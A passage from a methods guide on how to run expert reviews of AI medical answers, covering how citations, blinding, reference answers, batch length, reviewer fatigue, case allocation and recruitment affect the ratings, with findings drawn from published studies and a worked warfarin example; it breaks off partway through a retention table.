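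The two studies also differed in how the systems got their sources. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so an answer with more citations may have contained more information. In the researchers' comparisons, both systems worked from the same retrieved documents, which removes much of that advantage. Hou and colleagues also controlled for the length of each answer and for how much of its content was missing from the other answer. Any of these differences could help explain why extra citations were associated with more votes in one study and fewer in the other.

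Neither set of votes shows how often people opened the sources available to them. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may take lazy shortcuts when judging citations. They suggest giving judges a rubric for citations, or a tool that brings up the important passages.

The organiser can hide the citations while reviewers judge only medical correctness, and show them for a separate question about sources. If the organiser wants to know which system doctors would choose in practice, the citations should stay visible because they are part of the product.

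### Physicians who were satisfied with false references

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026), five physicians at an Israeli hospital asked questions about their own patients. In one stage, they questioned three AI systems themselves and rated the 75 answers. In the other, they submitted new questions and rated 100 answers without knowing where they came from. AI systems wrote 75 of these, and trained researchers wrote the other 25 without AI.

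A separate researcher checked whether the cited sources existed, whether the details were accurate, and whether each source was relevant. The physicians' satisfaction with the AI answers correlated only weakly and inconsistently with these measures. About 65% of GPT-o1's citations were to sources that did not exist, but this didn't noticeably lower its ratings. OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine, invented no references, but physicians were not more satisfied with its answers as a result.

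A study of five people can show that this happens, but not how often it would happen with other physicians. It also doesn't show that physicians can't spot bad references. The eight Likert items covered reliability, clarity, length and time saved, among other things, but none covered the citations, so a physician who found the advice sensible had little reason to look them up.

A review should not rely on an overall rating to check sources. Before the review begins, someone without medical training can check whether a paper exists and whether its authors and year are right. The physicians can then spend their time on whether the source supports the advice.

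### What only the passage reveals

A real paper from a good journal can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked ten AI systems 11,200 questions from 28 online question-and-answer communities, downloaded the cited web pages where they could, and had a language model grade 761,495 citations. The model's grades agreed well with human grades on samples of 200 (kappa 0.79 to 0.88).

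By this measure, 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source, and 27.1% were to a type of source unsuited to the field, such as a personal blog for a medical question. A reviewer can often notice an unsuitable source from its title or address, but she has to read the source passage to notice that it was misrepresented.

The choice of what to show reviewers could therefore change which system looks better. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%. Of Claude Haiku's citations, 30.1% used unsuitable sources and 12.3% misrepresented their sources. Reviewers who saw only titles would probably prefer GPT-5's citations, while those who read the passages might prefer Claude Haiku's. The gaps between the two systems are large, although the exact rates depend on the automatic grader and on the 58% of pages that the researchers managed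 to download.

Cited passages are less useful for finding omissions, because the AI chooses them to support what it wrote and won't cite a source for a warning it left out. The organiser should highlight the supporting lines and leave the rest of the section readable, rather than cutting the document down to the paragraph that matches the answer, as in the warfarin case. The organiser can also add an independent source, such as a current guideline, and show the same one with every system's answer to the question.

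### How much background to give

The HealthBench physicians disagreed more often when a case lacked context, which is a good reason to add some, but a full patient record takes a long time to read. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of patients with heart failure. They took an average of 10.3 minutes per patient with the record alone and 9.5 minutes when they also had an AI summary, a difference that could easily be chance. At that rate, the background alone would take about two hours for a batch of twelve cases.

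The physicians sped up with practice, from 12.5 minutes for their first patient to 8.6 for their last. They were about equally accurate with and without the summary. They valued its references to the original notes because these made checking easier, and some asked to see a source by hovering over a reference instead of scrolling to the end.

When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, so whoever writes the summary decides much of what the reviewer will know. For the warfarin case, three lines might be enough, covering the man's kidney and liver function, his other tablets, and any history of bleeding. A second doctor should check those lines against the record, since omitting one of his tablets could make a dangerous answer look safe.

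The organiser also has to decide whether the reviewer should see facts that the AI didn't have. Suppose the man's record shows severe kidney disease, but his question didn't mention it. Dr Osei may mark the answer down for ignoring the disease, while Dr Brandt may excuse the omission because the AI wasn't given that fact. Their scores would differ even though they agree about the medicine. The page should label which facts the AI received. If the review is about patient safety, the form can include separate questions on whether the answer was reasonable given those facts and whether it would be safe for this man.

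### Reference answers and anchoring

A reference answer for the warfarin case might advise paracetamol, a blood test if the man takes paracetamol for more than a few days, and a cold pack for the knee. It would reveal the omission, but Dr Osei might also mark the AI's answer down for not mentioning the cold pack, which is optional.

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgments to move towards whatever they saw first. It is hard to distinguish from learning. If Dr Osei lowers her score after reading the reference answer, she may have learned something from it, or it may only have pulled her judgment towards the expert's version.

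Experiments in which professionals grade AI answers with and without a reference are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from machine translation. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) had 20 volunteers, all professional translators or researchers with language-related degrees, rate the same 100 machine translations from Chinese into English. Each of four groups of five volunteers saw a different human translation as its reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

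Four groups rated machine translations, each against a different reference translation, and their average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. The translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference used the words "beyond your control", and 2.0, 2.0 and 2.8 in the groups whose references were worded differently. Five more people, who could read Chinese, rated the translations against the original text instead. They agreed with one another about as much as people who shared a reference did (kappa 0.190 and 0.197).

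Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed these conclusions in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The earlier study had reported that people who shared a reference agreed more than people with different references, whose kappa was 0.163. Ma and colleagues found mistakes in how it had calculated the margins of error, and after they corrected these, the difference was no longer significant. They also found no significant evidence of reference bias in a new experiment with crowd workers.

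Their objection to the average scores is weaker. They point out that individuals in one group, who all saw the same reference, had averages up to 0.97 points apart, while the highest and lowest group averages were only 0.76 apart. But each group's figure averages five people, which cancels much of the difference between individuals. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest person in a group ranged from 0.55 to 0.97 across the four groups. If people vary that much and the reference has no effect, the highest and lowest group averages should typically be only about 0.3 points apart. By this rough estimate, the references probably did change the scores in the 2016 study.

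The effect may be smaller with ordinary material. Fomicheva and Specia chose sentences for which the machine translation resembled some references much more than others. They also told people to compare the translation with the reference, so a lower score wasn't necessarily a mistake. Even a scoring formula, which can't be anchored, gives different results with different references. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) reports that the same output scored 91.62 against one reference and 86.67 against another.

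*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found anchoring on an AI's suggestions among crowd workers labelling ambiguous material, but leaves open whether experts would resist it better. Expertise probably doesn't give full protection. *REBEAL* (2026) cites Freitag and others, who note that errors in a reference can lead even expert raters to judge inconsistently. It also reports that human translations are no longer the best available, so a rater may be comparing a good translation with a worse one. An AI answer could likewise be better than a reference that an expert wrote in ten minutes.

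For most medical questions, a short list of required points helps reviewers more than a complete reference answer. Dr Osei can check for "Warns about regular paracetamol" without being influenced by a reference answer's wording or other content. A full reference answer works better when a question has one right answer, such as a dose calculation. If the organiser shows one for an open question, they should label it "one acceptable answer" instead of "correct answer".

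### What blinding can and cannot hide

In the hospital study, physicians gave AI answers a median score of 4.0 out of 5 whether or not they knew which system had produced them (p = 0.90). This comparison covers the 75 AI answers from each stage and excludes the 25 that people wrote.

This doesn't show that blinding is unnecessary, because the two stages used different questions and procedures. In the unblinded stage, the physicians could ask each system up to ten follow-up questions per case. In the blinded stage, trained researchers prompted the systems and gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style. If knowing that an AI wrote the answer lowered the scores, and being able to ask follow-up questions raised them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

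The study could also have missed a real effect. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of about half a point if scores had a standard deviation of 1. That is a large difference on a five-point scale. Each physician supplied a fifth of the ratings, so one person's habits could also have noticeably affected the result. To test the effect of blinding, the organiser would need to show the same answers to similar reviewers and randomly choose which of them see the system's name.

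In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers higher for reliability (p = 0.042), new information (p = 0.034) and clarity (p = 0.010), but not significantly higher overall (p = 0.10). With eight questions, some small p-values are likely by chance, and none of these three would pass a standard correction for multiple tests. The result is worth a larger study but is too weak to support a preference for human answers.

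Blinding takes none of the reviewers' time, so it is sensible to use it even without proof that it changes scores. But hiding the source's name may not be enough. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) shuffled the translations so that raters wouldn't learn which column came from which source. The raters sometimes recognised a source anyway, for example because it never adapted foreign names.

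Citations can also reveal which system wrote an answer. Miroyan and colleagues found that OpenAI's systems tended to cite mainstream news sites, while Perplexity's more often cited YouTube, social media and community blogs. When they compared a system with and without web search on a general chat site, they turned off its citations so they wouldn't bias the vote.

The organiser can give all answers the same font and citation style without changing their content. Rewriting the answers to the same length is more questionable, because reviewers would no longer be judging what the system wrote. After the last case, the organiser can ask reviewers to guess which system wrote each of a few answers. If they guess right much more often than chance, the report should describe the blinding as partial.

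### A page that asks for two judgments

An organiser can ask for a judgment before and after showing a source, to get the benefit of the source without losing the reviewer's independent opinion. Medicine already uses AI advice in this order. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a physician makes an initial judgment and the AI then offers suggestions, such as areas of a tissue sample that the physician may have overlooked. The study itself is about how physicians perceive AI systems, so it doesn't show whether this order leads to better judgments.

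For the warfarin case, the page could work like this:

1. Dr Osei reads the question, the background and the answer, with the citations hidden. She rates the statement "the answer leaves out nothing the patient needs" and saves her score, which she can no longer change.
2. The page opens the leaflet's whole section on other medicines, with the lines on ibuprofen highlighted. She marks whether they support the answer's claim.
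3. The page shows her first score again, and she either confirms it or enters a new one. If she changes it, she picks a reason, such as "the passage told me something new" or "I misread the answer".

The organiser stores both scores, the reason, and the time she spent on each step. The invented scores below show why both scores are useful. As before, suppose the right score is 2.

| | First score | After the whole section | After the ibuprofen paragraph only |
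|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Dr Brandt | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Dr Lin | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4.00 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Mean squared error | 4.67 | 0.67 | 7.33 |

The error in the doctors' scores falls sharply when they see the whole section, because it includes the paracetamol warning. When they see only the ibuprofen paragraph, everything they read supports the answer, so their scores rise and the error grows. The three doctors agree equally well in the last two columns, and better than they did at first. An organiser who stored only the final scores would see good agreement either way and could not tell that the ibuprofen paragraph had misled all three doctors.

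Even without knowing the right score, the organiser can learn from the change between the two scores. If nearly all reviewers change their scores in the same direction, the organiser should reread the passage to see whether it corrected or misled them. The organiser should also decide beforehand which score will count. The first score is better for measuring how far reviewers agree independently, and the second is usually better for deciding whether an answer is safe, provided the passage is complete.

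Reviewers may also stick to their first score, since changing it means admitting a mistake and choosing a reason. Asking for a reason when they confirm a score too would make both choices equally quick. Other reviewers may change their score because they take the request to reconsider as a hint that they got something wrong. Including a few cases where the passage adds nothing would show how often reviewers change their scores anyway.

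Reading the passage and reconsidering takes extra time. Dr Osei spent three minutes on the warfarin case, and at that pace twelve cases take 36 minutes. If the extra step adds two minutes per case, the batch takes an hour. None of the studies described here set out to measure whether displayed sources make reviewers quit. Ding and colleagues assigned citations at random, but they measured trust and checking, and their participants were paid members of the public doing a task that typically took 17 minutes. An organiser worried about attrition could ask for the second judgment only on answers that might cause harm, plus a random few of the rest.

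## Setting batch size and sharing out the cases

The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study judged answers in batches of nine. At their average speeds, nine answers took about 36 minutes rated whole and 69 minutes rated by sentence. A limit of nine cases therefore says little about how much of an evening a reviewer will lose. It is better to decide how many minutes a reviewer can spare in one sitting and work out the number of cases from that:

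cases per batch = minutes available / minutes per case.

| What the reviewer does | Time per case | Nine cases | Cases in 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the whole answer | 239 seconds | 36 minutes | 10 |
| Rates the whole answer, then again after reading a source (invented pace) | 300 seconds | 45 minutes | 8 |
| Rates six sentences | 460 seconds | 69 minutes | 5 |

The average time per case can be badly wrong for individual reviewers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories written by AI. The fastest typically took 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418, so nine pairs would take one 16 minutes and the other more than an hour. An organiser should time a few reviewers beforehand and plan for a pace that most of them can keep. The page can also offer reviewers the option to stop after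 40 minutes, once they have finished the current question.

### Sixty hours of work

Suppose the organiser wants to compare three systems on 100 questions, with three reviewers for each of the 300 answers. That makes 900 assignments, each giving one answer to one reviewer. At four minutes each, they take 60 hours in total. Twenty reviewers would do 45 assignments each, or three hours of work, in five batches of nine. If the form has three questions, the organiser collects 2,700 judgments.

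Small additions to the review can add hours of work. Including one hidden repeat per batch adds 100 assignments, or nearly seven hours across the panel. Rating each answer sentence by sentence would raise the total from 60 hours to 115, and each reviewer's share to almost six hours.

Bologna and colleagues used batches of nine throughout, so their study can't show whether six or fifteen would have worked better. None of the studies described here randomly assigned experts to different batch sizes for judging AI answers. The closest evidence comes from research on how survey length affects people's willingness to take part and on how long radiologists stay accurate.

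### Telling reviewers how long it will take

In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The longer the stated time, the fewer people started and finished. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) puts the start rates at 75%, 65% and 62%, so most of the drop in starts came between 10 and 20 minutes.

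In their own experiment, they invited 4,000 Austrian households to a survey announced as either 35 or 50 minutes long. The response rate was 38% for the shorter version and 34% for the longer one. Among people who answered online, about one in eight in both groups stopped partway through, and quality was not clearly worse in the longer version. Everyone received €5 in cash with the invitation and a promise of more, which may have made 50 minutes easier to accept than it would be for an unpaid physician.

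*Do shorter stated survey length and inclusion of a QR code* (2020), however, cites a study in which the announced length made no difference. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites several that found no link between length and participation when people weren't told the length. The invitation should still give both the time per batch and the total, because the people in those studies were answering one survey, while Dr Osei has to come back for four more batches. She is unlikely to do so if the first took twice as long as she expected. Both times should be based on a trial, since estimates tend to be too low. In the Austrian experiment, people in both groups took about ten minutes longer than announced.

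Short batches have a drawback too, because each break between batches is a chance for the reviewer to drop out. Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment in which fewer people responded to a 30-minute survey when researchers split it into two 15-minute parts. Splitting 45 answers into nine batches instead of five raises the number of breaks from four to eight.

There is less evidence on physicians themselves. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* pooled 72 trials of postal questionnaires, not specific to physicians, and found that the odds of a response were 1.58 times as high for shorter questionnaires. So if 40% of people would return the long version, about 51% would return the short one, although results varied widely between trials.

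Physicians may mind length less if they are rewarded for it. In *An Assessment of Incentive Versus Survey Length Trade-offs in a Web Survey*, Ziegenfuss, Niederhauser and colleagues (2013) let radiologists choose between a survey of five to seven minutes with no reward and a ten-minute one with either a $5 gift card or a chance to win an iPad. Of the 254 who responded, 85% took the longer survey. Only 4% of residents and fellows chose the short one, compared with 27% of staff with at least ten years' experience, so senior reviewers may value their time more than a small gift. The study doesn't cover the radiologists who ignored the invitation, and a few extra minutes is a much smaller request than three hours.

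### Fatigue and drifting standards

Galesic and Bosnjak also randomized the order of the question blocks, which let them separate the effect of a question's position from the effect of its content. People answered later questions faster, wrote less and varied their answers less. That looks like declining effort, but the survey asked for opinions, which have no right answers, so it could not show whether accuracy fell too.

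In radiology, biopsies and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts in England as they read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts did not miss more cancers as they read up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break. They got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55, and recalled fewer women for further tests, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case. Harder cases at the start can't explain the fall in recalls, because in half of the original trial two experts read each list in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

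Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) studied 2.9 million readings from Norway in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*. Radiologists there also became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through a batch, but the share of cancers they caught fell from 88.6% at the 10th case to 87.7% at the 60th and 85.9% at the 150th. These percentages cover only cancers that led to a recall after at least one of the two radiologists had flagged them, whereas the English study also counted cancers found within three years.

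Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that experts in both countries gradually demanded stronger signs before recalling a woman. An expert who starts out recalling women on faint suspicion can become much stricter and reduce false alarms without missing more cancers, but one who is already selective will soon miss more cancers by becoming stricter.

A similar drift could affect a question such as "could this answer harm the patient?" Dr Osei might tick "yes" for a doubtful answer early in the evening and let an equally doubtful one pass later. Schipper's standard slipped in much this way over one evening of judging reports. But reading mammograms is very different from reviewing AI answers. The English experts typically took 36 seconds per case, looking for something that fewer than one woman in a hundred had, whereas an AI answer takes minutes to read and often has some fault.

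A smaller study, *Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023), comes closer in pace. In it, 45 readers judged 40 three-dimensional breast scans at about 2.6 minutes per case. Twenty-one had breaks, usually every 40 minutes, and 24 worked straight through. Those without breaks reported more fatigue (44% against 33%), but both groups were 87% accurate. In the group without breaks, the typical share of cancers caught fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second. The set held only 19 cancers, so this drop amounts to about one cancer and could be chance. The groups also came mostly from different hospitals, so breaks may not be the only difference between them.

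The number of cases an expert can handle probably depends on how much each case contains. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, readers in training tended to become less accurate when a batch had more than 50 scans. The researchers suggest that the limit is lower than for mammograms because each scan has more images.

How tired reviewers are when they start may matter as much as the size of the batch. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes a study in which 40 radiologists and residents looked for fractures in 60 bone images, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. Their accuracy was at least 4% lower after the working day. Dr Osei judges her cases after evening clinic, so letting her do them on a Saturday morning might help more than cutting three cases from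 the batch.

In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), agreement among medical professionals judging AI answers was slight to fair in the first two batches and low in the last two. The researchers take this as a sign of how hard it is to make fine distinctions between long answers. Fatigue could also have contributed, as could differences between the batches.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the mood of about 3,500 tweets in batches of 500. The students were native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Over the same period, they gave the same label to more tweets in a row, though the increase was clear for only two of them.

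The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. The researchers recommend that everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. The window itself probably wouldn't improve agreement much. The later batches, which ran into tests and deadlines, had both the longest gaps and the lowest agreement, so busy or bored students could explain both. And a kappa of 0.98 with five labels means that pairs of students matched on more than 98% of tweets, many of them ambiguous, which is more consistent than people usually are when they label the same items twice. The students were supposed to work independently, but those who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been working together. A 48-hour deadline could also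 drive away the busiest physicians.

None of this gives an exact limit. Experts seem able to judge accurately for an hour or more, but many people don't want to spend that long. In a survey that Hanson and colleagues cite, members of German online panels put the maximum for a web survey at 20 to 28 minutes. Reviewers are therefore likely to want to stop before their accuracy drops. A batch of 20 to 40 minutes is a sensible starting point, with a save button so that they can stop sooner.

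### Dealing out the cases

In the plan for 20 reviewers, each sees 15 of the 100 questions, with all three systems' answers to each. The organiser can share them out in four steps:

1. Keep the three answers to a question together, so that a batch of nine answers covers three questions.
2. Give each question to three reviewers, and vary who works with whom.
3. Deal each reviewer's 15 questions into five batches at random, separately for every reviewer.
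4. Shuffle the questions within each batch and the three answers within each question.

Bologna and colleagues kept the three systems' answers to each question together so that reviewers wouldn't have to keep switching topics. This grouping also makes the comparison fairer, because a reviewer's strictness or tiredness affects all three systems equally. Reviewers averaged four minutes per answer with this arrangement. They would probably take longer if the answers were scattered across batches, because they would have to read each question three times.

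The drawback is that reviewers can use one answer as a reference for the next. If the second answer about the feverish child lists the warning signs, Dr Osei will notice that the third doesn't, but she has already scored the first, which may have left them out too. Shuffling the answers spreads the advantage of being scored early evenly across the systems but doesn't remove it. An organiser who needs to know how often one system's answers are unsafe, and not just which system is best, should give answers to the same question to different reviewers or put them in different batches.

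If every reviewer judged the same questions last, and standards slipped towards the end, the answers to those questions would look safer than they are. Giving each reviewer a separate random order spreads this effect across the questions, so it adds noise instead of bias. It also means that when someone stops early, the unfinished cases are not all the difficult ones.

Sharing out the cases needs the most planning. Bologna and colleagues divided six physicians into two groups of three and gave each group a different set of 50 questions. If one group had given lower scores, nobody could have told whether its members were stricter or its questions were harder. Readers could still compare the systems, but not the scores from one set of questions with those from the other.

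An *incomplete block design* avoids this. Each reviewer sees only part of the cases, and the organiser plans the parts so that they overlap. The smallest neat example with three reviewers per question has seven questions and seven reviewers, here called A to G:

| Question | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D |
| 2 | B, C, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |
| 4 | D, E, G |
| 5 | E, F, A |
| 6 | F, G, B |
| 7 | G, A, C |

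Each reviewer judges three questions, and every pair of reviewers shares exactly one. If A scores a point lower than B on question 1, and B scores a point lower than C on question 2, then A is probably about two points stricter than C, which their scores on question 7 can confirm. One shared question is weak evidence about any one pair, but a statistical model with a term for each reviewer and each answer combines all these comparisons.

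Twenty reviewers form 190 pairs. Each question goes to a group of three reviewers, which contains three pairs, so 100 questions produce 300 pairings and the average pair shares 1.6 questions. The overlap doesn't need to be perfectly even, so a short program can draw the groups at random a few thousand times and keep the most even draw.

Mixing the groups also limits the damage when reviewers quit. If three reviewers shared all 15 of their questions and two of them quit, all 15 questions would be left with one reviewer. In the mixed plan, two departures would typically leave only one or two questions with one reviewer.

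The organiser can add a question that everybody judges, to see directly which reviewers are strict. With 20 reviewers and three answers, that question takes 60 assignments instead of nine. The extra 51 take about three and a half hours of experts' time, so one such question is probably enough.

### More cases or more reviewers per case

The 900 assignments don't have to be three reviewers for each of 300 answers. One reviewer could judge each of 900 answers, or five could judge each of 180. For a system's average score, the uncertainty is roughly

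variance of the average = case variance / n + disagreement variance / (n × k),

where n is the number of questions and k the number of reviewers per answer. Each of the three systems gets 300 assignments, so n × k is always 300 and the second term doesn't change. The first term shrinks as n grows, which favours more questions with fewer reviewers on each.

The HealthBench physicians' labels give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Their case variance was about 0.067 and their disagreement variance 0.11. The last column repeats the reliabilities from the Spearman-Brown formula.

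| Reviewers per answer | Questions | Standard error of a system's pass rate | Reliability of one answer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.4 points | 0.38 |
| 3 | 100 | 3.2 points | 0.65 |
| 5 | 60 | 3.9 points | 0.75 |

An organiser who only wants to know how good each system is overall should use many questions and few reviewers on each. Identifying which particular answers are dangerous requires several reviewers per answer, because a single opinion is too unreliable to act on. Extra questions also take up the organiser's time, since someone has to find each one, add the background and perhaps write a list of required points.

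With only one reviewer per answer, though, nobody can measure agreement between reviewers. A mixed plan would allow this for some answers with the same 300 assignments per system. Three reviewers could judge each answer to 60 questions, and one reviewer could judge each answer to another 120.

The formula leaves out differences in how strict or partial individual reviewers are, which were small among the HealthBench physicians. Where taste matters more, the total number of reviewers becomes important. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, preferences typically varied more between readers (variance 0.38) than between pairs of stories (0.28). Each comparison of two systems used seven readers and 20 pairs, so these two sources added about 0.38/7 + 0.28/20 = 0.068 to the variance of the result. Doubling the pairs would have cut that to 0.061, while doubling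 the readers would have cut it to 0.041. Organisers asking about tone or empathy should expect something similar and recruit more reviewers, even if each judges fewer cases.

### Signs of inattention

The page can record how long each case takes and what the reviewer enters, and the organiser can check both after every batch. Three changes are worth looking into, but each can have a harmless cause.

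| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case falls | The reviewer has learned the form | See whether she still catches planted errors |
| The same score for case after case | Most of the answers are equally good | Compare her scores with those of others who judged the same answers |
| Comments become shorter or stop | The same fault keeps coming up | See whether the comments still name a particular fault |

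A drop in time per case is the weakest of the three signs. The English mammogram readers sped up by a quarter without missing more cancers. The students labelling tweets went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but speed had no clear relation to agreement. The steepest drop in agreement came after their pace had levelled off.

Runs of identical answers can easily be mistaken for carelessness when one answer is common. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when a labeller's average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. But given how often each label appeared in their final data, someone carefully labelling cases in random order would average runs of about 1.6. The students' average runs rose from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, from slightly below that figure to slightly above it. In a review where 90% of answers pass, a careful reviewer would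 average runs of more than five and have a 39% chance of passing all nine answers in a batch (0.9⁹), so a fixed threshold would wrongly flag much of the panel.

The story study shows how hard it is to judge a fast reviewer. The researchers kept the student who typically took 108 seconds per pair because the student was an English major and professional reader, worked at a steady pace throughout, and had little influence on the results. When the researchers recalculated the preference rates without each student in turn, removing this one changed the rates by 0.2 to 1.9 points, while removing some slower students changed them by up to 4.1 points.

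The first two reasons are plausible, though the pace is remarkable. Two stories came to about 1,070 words, so the student would have had to read about 590 words a minute, even if the six choices on each pair took no time. The third reason is weaker than it looks. Readers preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time overall. If one of the seven had clicked at random, choosing those stories 50% of the time, removing that person would have raised the figure by only 0.9 points. Leaving out one reviewer at a time is a useful check on whether the conclusion depends on any one person, but it can easily miss a careless reviewer and may flag one with unusual but considered opinions.

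Planted errors and hidden repeats are better tests of attention. Random order also lets the organiser check the panel as a whole by comparing scores from the first and last questions in each batch. With 20 reviewers completing five batches each, there are 300 scores for each position. If reviewers call about 10% of answers harmful, a difference of more than about five percentage points would suggest that their standards are slipping during a batch and that the batches are too long.

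The organiser can also ask reviewers whether they feel tired. After the story study, three of the seven students said they had felt tired, and one of the three thought tiredness had changed their answers. A reviewer who reports tiredness after the second batch can take a week off before the third.

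## Recruiting reviewers and tracking who stops

The plan for 900 assignments depends on 20 reviewers who each judge 45 answers. To get them, the organiser will probably have to invite several hundred professionals, because most people who receive an invitation never judge a case. Counting people at five stages shows where they leave:

1. **Invited:** the expert received an invitation.
2. **Consented:** the expert agreed to take part.
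3. **First case:** the reviewer submitted all the judgments for one case.
4. **Each later case:** the reviewer submitted the second, the third and so on.
5. **Finished:** the reviewer submitted every assigned case.

Attrition covers only the losses after consent. Ignoring or declining an invitation is *non-response*, which has different causes and different remedies.

### Volunteers who never judged a case

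Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, tested AI-written instructions that tell patients how to take a medicine. They emailed 1,111 invitations to doctors, nurses and dentists in Brazil's public health system. Those who consented received training through texts, videos and online meetings. Each reviewer then used a simulated prescribing system to write a prescription for an invented patient. They read the instructions that one of three AI models produced for it, rated ten statements and marked any errors. Each reviewer had at least three cases, and none were paid.

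| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,111 | |
| Consented | 134 | 12.1% |
| Completed a first evaluation | 62 | 46.3% |
| Finished | 61 | 98.4% |

Of the 73 people who dropped out after consenting, 72 left before completing an evaluation, so shortening the later part of the work could have kept one more reviewer at most. Asking for less work overall might still have persuaded more people to consent or begin, but three cases was already a modest request.

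The 72 may include people who never opened the page, people who gave up during the training and people who abandoned the first case halfway. A reminder might bring back the first group, but the others may need shorter training or a simpler form. The organiser can tell these groups apart by recording when each person opens the training, finishes it, opens the first case and submits it.

Of the study's 48 tests, which combined 16 patient scenarios with three models, two had no reviewer and eight had only one. Reis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recruiting and the random assignment of cases. The assignment seems to have been the bigger problem. Physicians completed 145 evaluations of their 30 tests, nearly five per test, but one scenario received 28 evaluations and another only three. If the system had given each new reviewer the test with the fewest evaluations so far, every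 test would have had several.

The organiser of the 900 assignments can avoid the same gaps by giving reviewers their cases when they open a batch. If the organiser gives out cases when volunteers consent, and half of the volunteers never begin, those volunteers' cases will go unreviewed.

### Early exits in other studies

Clinicians often leave other online tasks early too. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, recruited 300 doctors and medical students, partly through social media, to solve ten short clinical cases. They analysed responses from only 76. Most of those excluded had quit after one or two questions, and others had rushed through or typed nonsense. The trial needed about 168 participants to detect the effect it was designed to detect, so 76 was far too few.

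The paper's counts don't add up. It reports 244 exclusions, but 300 minus the 76 people kept is 224, which also matches the reported drop-out rate of 74.6%, so the 244 is probably a typing error. The paper also gives the number kept as 78 in one place, and its table of participants covers 74. Publishing the number of people at every stage makes such mistakes easy to find.

In Turnbull, O'Connor and colleagues' (2015) *Allowing Physicians to Choose the Value of Compensation for Participation*, 685 eligible intensive care physicians began a survey with ten brief clinical scenarios, and 630 finished. Of the 55 who stopped, 32 had answered none of the scenarios, and the other 23 had typically answered four.

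Some people who stop are still willing to finish. Perrier, Persaud and colleagues (2015), in *Using a systematic review in clinical decision making*, had physicians read a summary of research on blood-thinning drugs and apply it to a patient. Of the 67 who began, 56 finished. But 25 of those 56 had left to do other work, and the website had locked them out after three hours away. If the researchers hadn't contacted them, the completion rate would have been 46% instead of 84%. The website had also made returning physicians start again from the beginning, so the researchers changed it to let people resume where they had stopped.

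Cases can go unfinished for reasons other than reviewers quitting. *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare* describes a review of ClinicalKey AI, a system that answers clinicians' questions. Of the 614 answers that reviewers could evaluate, 41 physicians and pharmacists completed evaluations of 426. The study's abstract gives no reason for the other 188. Reviewers may have dropped out, the deadline may have passed, or some answers may have needed a specialist the panel lacked.

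The workload may have contributed. Two clinicians judged each answer independently, and a third broke the tie when they disagreed, which happened 39.4% of the time. If that share applies to answers, the 426 reviewed answers required about 1,020 evaluations, or 25 per clinician. Reviewing all 614 would have required about 1,470, or 36 per clinician. An organiser who plans for only two evaluations per answer, with none for tie-breaking, will have too few reviewers even if none of them quit.

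### Drawing a retention curve

A *retention curve* shows the share of reviewers who are still taking part after each case. The organiser can start it from everyone who consented or from everyone who judged a first case, but should state which. The loss at any step is

loss = (reviewers at the previous case − reviewers at this case) / reviewers at the previous case.

Rahm, Töllner and colleagues' (2021) *Effects of realistic e-learning cases on students' learning motivation during COVID-19* provides numbers to practise on. In the study, 198 medical students had to work through one online patient case a week for ten weeks. After each case, they could choose to fill in a ten-item questionnaire about it.

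| Case | Students who evaluated it | Change from the previous case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | |
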